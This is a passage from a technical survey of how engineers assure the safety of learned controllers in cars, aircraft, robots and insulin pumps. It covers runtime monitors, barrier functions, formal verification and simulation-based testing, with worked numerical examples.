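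As a remedy, they propose that the gate certify a set of permitted actions before the planner chooses, with a limit on the chance that the set contains a dangerous action. The planner's choice then cannot raise the risk above that limit. However, the limit applies to a single decision, and the risk accumulates over many decisions. At ten decisions a second, a risk of one in a million per decision allows up to a 3.6% chance of failure in an hour.

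An alarm that is right once in 1,000 times is worth acting on if preventing one accident does more good than about 1,000 needless interventions do harm. The harm depends on how the system responds. A taxi that slows briefly might meet this condition, but one that stops dead on a motorway probably would not, because the stop can itself cause a crash.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated such a break-even point for simulated robot arms. A monitor could stop an attempt at a task and start again, which saves time if the attempt was going to fail and wastes time otherwise. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

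p/(1 − p) × (average time saved per failure) / (cost of a needless restart).

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do worse than no detector if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, although failures were common (66 in 481 attempts in one condition). One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than no monitor. The calculation counts only time and restarts, so a company trying to prevent deaths could reasonably accept many more false alarms.

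The experiment also showed how much an alarm's value depends on the available response. Of those 66 failures, only 14 included a moment when carrying on still had an estimated even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither option offered that chance at any point the researchers checked.

### A time budget at 30 metres a second

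A correct alarm is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. Detection, alert, takeover and manoeuvre must together take less time than the hazard allows. For a car that has to stop before an obstacle, the condition is

(detection + alert + takeover) + v/2a ≤ d/v,

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and d the distance at which the sensors can first detect the obstacle.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) and its sensors can detect a stationary lorry from 200 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 125 metres, which it covers in 4.2 seconds. If detecting the lorry and alerting the driver take half a second each, the driver has 3.2 seconds to take control and brake.

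The margin is sensitive to conditions:

| Speed | Braking | Detection distance | Time left for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 200 m | 3.2 s |
| 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 200 m | 4.9 s |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 150 m | 1.5 s |
| 30 m/s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 200 m | 0.7 s |

The budget has to allow for slow drivers, because measured takeover times vary widely. If drivers take control in 3 seconds on average, the first row is just about adequate for the average driver, but a driver who needs 5 seconds begins braking only 20 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 26 metres a second.

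A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during the 10-second wait in UN Regulation No. 157. This kind of handback works for something the car can foresee, such as the end of a mapped area, but not for a lorry that comes into view 200 metres away. The car has to brake for the lorry by itself, and it needs only 90 metres to stop because it doesn't have to alert the driver and wait for a takeover.

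The same problem can arise in an aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor radioed three times and a warning sounded in the cockpit, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond, so no alert could have been early enough. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up.

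A fallback can also act too early. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they felt they had to. Based on when the pilots acted, engineers judged that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance to an alert pilot if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. This matters for safety as well as comfort. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

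### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance, in which the main controller can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a human pilot.

Runtime assurance is attractive because testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. In commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing such a rate per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. With runtime assurance, engineers can focus their proofs on a monitor, switch and backup that are much simpler than the main controller. They still need some confidence in the main controller, since a system that keeps switching to its backup is of little use.

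The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Its backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the main controller's whole job. A driverless taxi's backup, for example, must be able to stop the car safely but need not find the passenger's destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes what to do but has authority to act only as long as the monitor can justify it.

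To design the switch, engineers distinguish between allowed and recoverable states. A state is a set of quantities such as the car's position and speed. It is allowed if it breaks no safety rule at that moment, such as a rule against touching a wall. It is recoverable if the backup can take over from there and keep the car in allowed states from then on. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state but not a recoverable one.

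The switching condition follows from this distinction. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

To prove that this works, suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the command goes through, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the backup takes over, the next state is recoverable because the backup can continue what it has begun. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves the recoverable states. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so a company can retrain that controller without repeating the proof. A record of test miles without incident gives no such guarantee after the software changes.

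For a car that approaches an obstacle, the recoverable states are those with

d ≥ vt + v²/2a,

where t is the delay before the brakes act. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car covers 10 metres during the delay and 33 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while at least 43 metres remain.

For more complex systems, engineers often cannot write the recoverable states as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each step and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. This method handles changing surroundings better, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

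Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. If the switch does this as soon as the state is safe again, the system may flip rapidly between controllers. This flipping, called chatter, can wear out brakes and other parts. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

The standards body ASTM has turned the idea into guidance for aircraft makers. The first edition of its standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer mentions unmanned aircraft in its title. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-stage assurance for functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues,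 a group that included people from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasoning behind the revision. Approval still depends on the evidence an applicant gives the aviation authority about a particular aircraft.

### Barrier functions and shields

A control barrier function can intervene more gradually than Simplex, which switches abruptly from one controller to the other. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the set of recoverable states and zero at its edge, then limit how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. A filter rules out commands that would break this limit and passes on the remaining command closest to the main controller's choice.

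For the car, ignoring the delay, h can be the spare distance d − v²/2a. Suppose the engineers require that h never shrink by more than its own value per second. At 20 metres a second with 20 metres to spare, the main controller can do anything except accelerate. With 10 metres to spare at the same speed, the filter requires braking of at least 3 metres per second squared, and with nothing to spare it requires the full 6. A passenger would feel the car slow gradually instead of making an emergency stop.

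Hobbs and colleagues say such filters remove chatter, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among their weaknesses, along with the computing time needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The paper also criticises blending the two controllers' commands, because this makes verification difficult, and computing every state the system could reach, because this is slow and tends to produce overly cautious bounds. It favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines, which would include many cars and small drones.

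Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A shield removes dangerous actions from the options before the software chooses, and it can do so both during training and in service. Alshiekh and colleagues published *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* in 2018, and later papers that cite it include *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). One known problem is that a system can reach a state in which the shield permits no action. This could happen to a taxi boxed in by traffic on a flooding street if its shield forbade both stopping and moving.

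### When the sensor is wrong

The proof for Simplex covers the backup and the switch, but not the perception they rely on. Suppose the car's sensor overstates distances by 10%. When it reports 43.3 metres, the obstacle is 39.4 metres away. The monitor switches to the backup at that reading, as designed. The car then covers 10 metres before the brakes act and has 29.4 metres left, about 4 metres less than it needs to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 7 metres a second, or 15 miles an hour, even though every part that the proof covers has worked correctly.

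If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10%, they can have the monitor switch at a reading of 47.7 metres, though this means braking earlier than necessary when the sensor is accurate. Such a margin does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, as when the taxi's software classifies black water as wet asphalt.

The proof also depends on a model of the car. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car that began braking 43 metres from the obstacle would hit it at 14 metres a second. Auto GCAS guards against some of these failures by checking the systems it relies on and not activating when one has a fault. With a failed navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and "recover" into the ground.

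Wan and colleagues prove that imperfect sensing places a limit on every possible gate. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as deep water and wet asphalt. Let α be the limit on the chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous action, β the allowed chance of needlessly refusing a safe one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the sensor readings are in the two situations. Then

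α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are identical, δ is 0. A gate with at most a 1% chance of sending the taxi into deep water must then stop it for wet asphalt at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.5, the gate might stop the taxi needlessly only 49% of the time. Better software cannot overcome this limit, but a depth gauge in the underpass could, because it would make the readings different.

A shield can account for uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents one that does not need to know the true state and aims to make it very likely, though not certain, that the agent stays safe. In a case study, agents were less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than with shields that assume perfect perception.

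### Proofs about learned controllers

Researchers can try to prove properties of a neural network itself instead of surrounding it with safeguards. A neural network verifier considers every input in a region at once, rather than one at a time as a test does, and either confirms that the output stays within bounds or looks for a counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, explains how to use it to certify that a controlled system is stable or stays within a barrier.

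*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood is too high. The goal was to prove that the level never exceeds a safe maximum, however long the treatment lasts. A limit on each single dose guarantees this for the whole course. At its peak, the dose may add no more than the safe maximum minus the current level. With a maximum of 20 units and a current level of 12, the dose may add no more than 8. Earlier doses are already wearing off, so the total stays below 20, and the same reasoning applies to each later dose.

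A verifier can check whether the network respects the limit for a single dose. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, confirms that respecting the limit at each dose is enough to guarantee safety over any number of doses. A verifier alone could not guarantee this, because it analyses the network without following the drug through the body over time.

The guarantee, though strong, covers only a simplified body with a single compartment, and doses far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next. The model assumes patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein. The safety property also sets no minimum dose, so a network that never gave the antibiotic would satisfy it while the infection went untreated. Like the car, the system also needs an accurate reading. If a blood test shows 12 units when the true level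 is 14, a dose that the proof permits could raise the level to 22.

Other recent work uses learning to build the safeguard. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a neural network learns which states a fixed backup controller can recover from, and a verifier checks the result. The certified network can then filter the actions of any main controller, even for systems whose recoverable states nobody can write as a formula. However, the verification uses a second network that imitates the system's behaviour, and the guarantee depends on that imitation being exact. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a filter that needs no model when in use, but its safety certificate holds only for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and few vehicles are linear near the limits of their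 tyres.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the camera, the software that interprets its images and the controller as one system, and checks whether any sequence of perception errors within a stated bound could lead to an accident. One example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second and follows the centreline using a camera on its wing. If the controller is unsafe and simple enough to analyse exactly, the method also produces the sequence of errors that causes the failure, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

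The proof holds only if the errors stay within the assumed bound. A narrow bound may leave out errors that occur in fog or glare, but a wide one may make it impossible to certify a controller that is in fact safe. Engineers usually have to estimate the bound from data, so the rule of three applies again. If they check 3,000 independent images and find no error outside the bound, they can be 95% confident only that such errors occur in at most 1 image in 1,000. At ten images a second, that could still mean one every 100 seconds. Successive images from the same camera are not independent, so 3,000 frames from one sunny afternoon would support a much weaker claim.

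## Simulation studies

Engineers can test a controller in far more situations in simulation than they could stage on a public road. But simulation, like a proof, depends on assumptions, mainly about how people, sensors and physical objects behave.

In a driving simulator, the software under test receives simulated sensor data and issues a command. The simulator calculates where the car and everyone around it will be a fraction of a second later, generates new sensor data, and repeats the cycle. Engineers call this a closed-loop test because the software's decisions affect what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the software gets a fixed recording, and engineers compare its planned path with the one the recorded driver took.

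Open-loop tests are cheaper than closed-loop tests but can mislead. Those that measure only distance from a recorded path can rate a plan that strays one metre and hits a cyclist above one that strays 20 metres because it stops safely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving methods and found no correlation between path error and closed-loop driving scores. A score that also took safety into account predicted closed-loop results better but still ranked some methods in the wrong order.

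### Replaying and reconstructing real events

The easiest way to get a realistic scenario is to start from a recording. Waymo tested its cars around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel, who sometimes took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how engineers used simulation to find out whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and runs the same software version on the recorded sensor data. Engineers then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

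Some overlaps between vehicles in a simulation do not represent real collisions. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the operator did, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and drives through it. Engineers then have to simulate how that vehicle's driver would have reacted, so the result depends partly on a model of human behaviour.

Recordings from test drives contain few severe crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied crashes between human drivers instead. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and obtained records for 92. They excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles, motorcycles or trailers, or that happened on unmapped roads or roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, which left 72. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would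 use the results, reconstructed the movements in each crash from police reports, photographs and other material.

The Waymo team then replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, in 52 simulations, and the responder, who had to react, in 39. Software that keeps to the speed limit may reach a junction later than the speeding driver it replaces and miss the crash by luck, so the team adjusted the starting point to make the two vehicles meet if neither took evasive action. The other driver never braked or swerved, which usually made the test harder than reality. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

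As initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes, mostly because it did not run red lights, drift out of its lane or turn into a gap that was too small. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving, and reduced the severity of four. The other three, in which another vehicle struck the car from behind, were unchanged. In one of the four milder crashes, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles an hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 miles an hour and the risk from 48% to 37%.

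These are good results, but Waymo produced them itself, and the sample is small. By the rule of three, 52 successes in 52 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% in similar crashes. The simulations also used average sensor performance and left out most surrounding traffic because the records did not include it. Every crash with a recorded road surface happened on a dry road.

The choice of crashes matters even more, because the crashes show how people fail. Software can avoid some human failures, such as drunk driving, but it may fail in ways that people do not, for instance by classifying black water as wet asphalt. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers may also misjudge what an automated car is about to do and cause new kinds of crashes.

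### Generating scenarios and searching for failures

Engineers can create many more tests by varying a scenario. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the car's lane. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed. For each combination, they calculated the braking needed to avoid a collision.

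Ignoring reaction time, a car closing on the one ahead at speed v across a gap g must brake at v²/2g or more to avoid a collision. With a gap of 10 metres, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared, and a closing speed of 10 metres per second requires 5. The team compared the required braking with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins, left out cases that needed harder braking than any they had observed, and tested the riskiest remaining cases most densely. They counted a case as a failure if any of three runs ended in a collision.

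They built 14 such scenarios, which cover 71.5% of crash types in city driving, and used them to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed six according to the paper's abstract and eight according to its introduction. Either way, it failed the overall test, which requires a pass in every scenario.

Waymo has a much larger catalogue. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports over 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. To check for important gaps, engineers compared the catalogue with collisions that had occurred in simulation after test drivers took over. This can reveal a gap only if the missing situation came up during road tests.

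Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of working through a catalogue of scenarios. In a simulation of a self-driving car, a learning algorithm controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor errors. The algorithm earns a reward for causing a crash and loses some of it for each improbable disturbance, which steers it towards the most likely way for the car to fail. For example, one crash might require a pedestrian to step out (1 chance in 100) while the camera misses her for a second (1 in 1,000), and another might require a series of odd movements with a combined probability of 1 in 10 million. The first is 100 times as likely, so engineers should normally fix it first.

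*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to help aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The tests covered encounters between two and three aircraft and compared the prototypes with the older system, TCAS. The developers received the results in time to change the design. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than an earlier search method and found them more efficiently, although the simulated pedestrians and sensors still needed to be more realistic.

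Engineers can use a search like this to find what to fix, but it does not give them a crash rate, because the algorithm is designed to make the simulated world more dangerous than the real one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more frequent, but it corrects for this afterwards. Let x be everything that happens in one simulated trip, P(x) its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. After n trips in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is

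(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if trip i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The ratio P/q is the weight of the trip. An event that is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as in ordinary traffic counts for one-thousandth.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on 1 trip in 10,000 and the car crashes in 2% of such cases. The true rate is then 2 crashes per million trips, and a simulation of ordinary traffic would need about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If engineers make the cut-in happen on half of all trips, 10,000 trips include about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. They then weight each crash by the true cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.02, and dividing it by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of 2 per million with one five-thousandth as many trips.

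The method works badly if engineers make the wrong events more frequent. Suppose the car also crashes without a cut-in on one in a million trips, which raises the true rate to 3 per million. About 199 of every 200 batches of 10,000 trips would include no such crash and give an estimate near 2 per million. The other batch would include one, with a weight of about 2, and give an estimate of roughly 200 per million. The average over many batches would be right, but a company that ran only one batch would probably get a figure that is too low. If the altered traffic left out some kind of crash altogether, even the average would be too low.

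On a real road, many vehicles can each make many moves, so engineers cannot easily choose by hand which moves to simulate more often. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose. Most simulated vehicles behave naturally, but the network occasionally makes one cut in or brake. The weight of a trip is the product of the weights at each moment, and moments of natural behaviour have a weight of 1.

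Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and offers nothing to learn from. The "dense" version deletes the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the total in that experiment, and joins the rest together.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million short trips in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in traffic altered by the trained network, about 1/2,100 as many. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, so each was counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln car, driven by Autoware software, on two tracks where it reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one, instead of more than 20 million on each.

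They call the method unbiased, meaning that its average result equals that of their simulated ordinary traffic. They checked this by running 234 million trips in that traffic. At their reported crash rate, those trips would have produced only about 37 crashes, which they then divided into four types. The check is reasonable for the overall crash rate but weak for the rarer crash types.

The result is accurate for real roads only if P matches real traffic. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in on 1 trip in 2,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 that P assumes, the true rate is 10 per million, but the simulation still gives 2 per million, however many trips it runs. The study varied only the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, and left out weather.

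Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later used the approach to estimate that Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Commercial robotaxis run different software, so this estimate doesn't indicate how safe they are. The simulated traffic also exposed faults that nobody had listed in advance. For example, the car failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and the developers fixed the fault after learning of it.

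### World models that learn from video

In the simulators above, engineers specify much of how traffic and sensors behave. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from video to predict what cameras will record next, given what the car or robot does. Waymo (2026) has built one on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a short text instruction, and the road layout through a separate control. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

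Simulating floods is attractive for a taxi company whose cars have never encountered one. However, Waymo published no measurement of how closely the simulations match real driving. A simulated flood can look convincing to a person but still reflect a laser or affect a car's braking differently from a real one.

Other developers have published some figures for driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked whether a planner makes the same decisions from a real image and from the simulator's version of it. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of images. Even at that rate, a car that replans every 0.53 seconds would on average get a different go-or-stop decision about once every 53 seconds. The check covers only the images, not whether the simulated traffic moves like real traffic.

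*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in simulation and in real vehicles. The simulated and real-world rankings matched for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 (1 or −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line). The correlations are presumably negative because versions with higher simulated scores made fewer of these errors on the road. With only six versions, the true correlation behind the −0.84 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.98, and the figures come from Xiaomi itself.

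Robot arms offer more evidence, because a failure such as dropping a mug hurts nobody and researchers can repeat the same trial in simulation and in reality. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulated scores of eight robot controllers correlated at 0.989 with their places on a leaderboard of real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, each tested on the same 90 trials. In that study, however, the world model was given the actions for each trial and only predicted their results. The actions may reveal the outcome, for instance when an arm goes back for a second attempt. The test also does not show whether a controller would act the same way on simulated images as on real ones.

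Simulated and real success rates can be perfectly correlated even when the simulation greatly underestimates failures. Suppose three controllers succeed in 99%, 89% and 79% of simulated attempts but only 90%, 80% and 70% of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, but the best controller fails ten times as often in reality as in the simulation. This error may not matter to a developer choosing between versions, but a company deciding whether a machine is safe enough to release needs to know the real failure rate.

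World models tend to overestimate how well controllers perform. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), controllers scored slightly higher in the world model than in reality, even though every trial began from a situation like those in the model's training data. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they were, though that comparison used only five real attempts per task and controller. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that world models show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. For a controller that succeeded 10% of the time, the trend line for the older models gives a success rate of about 18%. Extra training largely removed this bias, but the study measured it against another simulator rather than real robots.

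World models also do worse in unfamiliar places. *PolaRiS* (2025) tested controllers in scenes that a video model had not seen and found that the model clearly misranked the controllers. Simulations reconstructed from the actual scenes ranked them accurately. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the controllers tested. A new controller may reach situations that the older ones never did, or exploit a flaw in the simulator.

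### Virtual patients with diabetes

Medicine has a longer record of using a simulator accepted by a regulator. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose and doses insulin automatically, so a fault in its controller could kill. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of such controllers, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The FDA accepted it for preclinical work, not as a replacement for trials in people.

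*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists the simulator's four parts as a virtual patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, the controller and an insulin pump. They form a closed loop. The patient eats a simulated meal, the sensor reports a glucose level, the controller chooses a dose, the pump delivers it, and equations for the stomach, gut and bloodstream give the next level. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that closed-loop simulation is necessary because tests of separate pieces of code cannot show how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism.

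A virtual patient is a set of values for these equations, such as sensitivity to insulin. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the builders drew the values at random from a joint distribution. A joint distribution preserves the links between values. If patients who absorb food quickly tend to need more insulin, drawing each value separately would create combinations that rarely occur in real people. The original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

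Later work corrected several errors. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, the danger it was supposed to reveal. In 2013 its developers changed how it modelled insulin's action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, both early versions also gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. Its curves closely matched glucose sensor recordings from real patients. This is good evidence that the virtual patients are realistic, but only trials of the controllers in people can show whether those that do best in simulation are also the safest.

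*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator leaves out physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply. The study used an alternative population that other researchers had built from the data of 20 real patients who ate and exercised. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* acknowledges that a widely used commercial version of the simulator has also left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity.

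Tests can also use very few virtual patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a reinforcement-learning controller on 20. If none of 20 randomly drawn patients had dangerously low blood glucose, the share of the simulated population that would have it could still be as high as 14%. Simulating more patients takes little computation, so there is little reason to stop at 20. However, adding patients would not show how the controller handles exercise if none of them exercise.

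### Checking whether a simulator is credible

The main objection to simulation is that it leaves out hazards its builders did not imagine. A world model does not solve this problem, because someone still has to think of requesting a flooded underpass. Random traffic can reveal unexpected faults in the car, as happened with Autoware at roundabouts, but it cannot produce hazards that the simulator does not model, such as a clogged drain.

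Simulators can also get people's reactions wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that in crashes produced by two existing scenario generators, the other driver mostly accelerates into the conflict, whereas real drivers increasingly brake. A car's pass or fail against such simulated drivers may therefore not hold in real traffic. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo described its model of human behaviour as unfinished research.

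Defenders of simulation reply that developers can measure how far to trust a simulator. This credibility assessment, which manufacturers are also expected to carry out under the UN driving rules, has three main parts: comparison with real events, sensitivity analysis and stated limits of use.

The comparison has to use events that the builders kept out of the simulator's training data, since a model may reproduce that data without being able to predict new events. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tests the simulated reactions of other vehicles by comparing their time to collision, strongest acceleration and relative speed with those of 1,715 vehicles in recordings that were not used to train the simulated drivers. But each simulated episode lasts only six seconds, which is too short to test how errors build up over a journey.

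In a sensitivity analysis, engineers vary uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 20 metres a second when an obstacle appears 45 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it stops with less than 2 metres to spare. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it hits the obstacle at 2 metres a second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds but braking at 5 metres per second squared, it hits at 7 metres a second, or 16 miles an hour. Simply counting the original case as an avoided crash would overstate the certainty of the result. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their avoided crashes had similarly small margins, but they varied only the timing of some traffic lights in their reconstructions.

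When developers state a simulator's limits, users know which results to disregard. A doctor who knows that the diabetes simulator leaves out exercise will not rely on it to approve a controller for runners. But developers can only state the limits they know about, and the 2008 simulator was in use before its developers corrected its figures for hypoglycaemia.

A simulator's predictions are easiest to check against real driving data for common events. Estimating a rate to within 30% takes about 30 events. At the human crash rate that Feng and colleagues use, 1.9 per million miles, a fleet would record 30 crashes in about 16 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, so a company of that size has enough data to test its simulator's overall crash rate. To test the rate of deaths, it would need about 2.8 billion miles at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.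 Developers can check near misses and minor crashes instead, but they must then assume that a simulator that is accurate for those is also accurate for deaths.

Simulation works well for finding faults and comparing software versions, and with good validation it can estimate the rate of common crashes. It cannot yet establish a death rate on its own, and validation against past events cannot rule out a hazard that was absent from them. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo similarly considered neither simulation nor real driving enough on its own to decide that a car is ready.

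## Tests in the place of use

Simulation leaves out hazards that its builders did not imagine, so developers also test systems where people will use them. Because failures there can hurt people, developers usually approach full release in stages: a closed course or test rig, silent mode, supervised use and a limited release.

### What each stage adds

On a closed course, engineers test real hardware in situations they stage. For the driverless taxi, they can fill a dip in the track with dark water and measure how well the laser sensor detects it and how the brakes perform when wet, both of which they would have to assume in a simulator. But they still choose every situation, so they can overlook one.

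In silent mode, the software runs in real street conditions, including glare, roadworks and missing data, and its mistakes hurt no one. But as in open-loop tests, engineers don't find out what its decisions would have led to.

In supervised use, the system acts and a person stands ready to intervene. This lets engineers see whether small errors build up, how other people react to the system and how much work the supervision takes. But a good supervisor stops dangerous failures early, so engineers have to estimate how those failures would have ended.

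A limited release removes the supervisor but restricts the place, the hours or the number of vehicles. It is the first real test of the fallback with no one on board to help. The company learns, for example, whether a taxi in trouble gets out of traffic on its own and how long an employee takes to reach it. The company should decide beforehand under what conditions it will expand or withdraw the service, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat whatever happened as good enough.

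### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call a test in silent mode a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model on new patients, in the setting where it is meant to work, without affecting their care. Researchers can therefore check the model's predictions against outcomes that the model did not influence.

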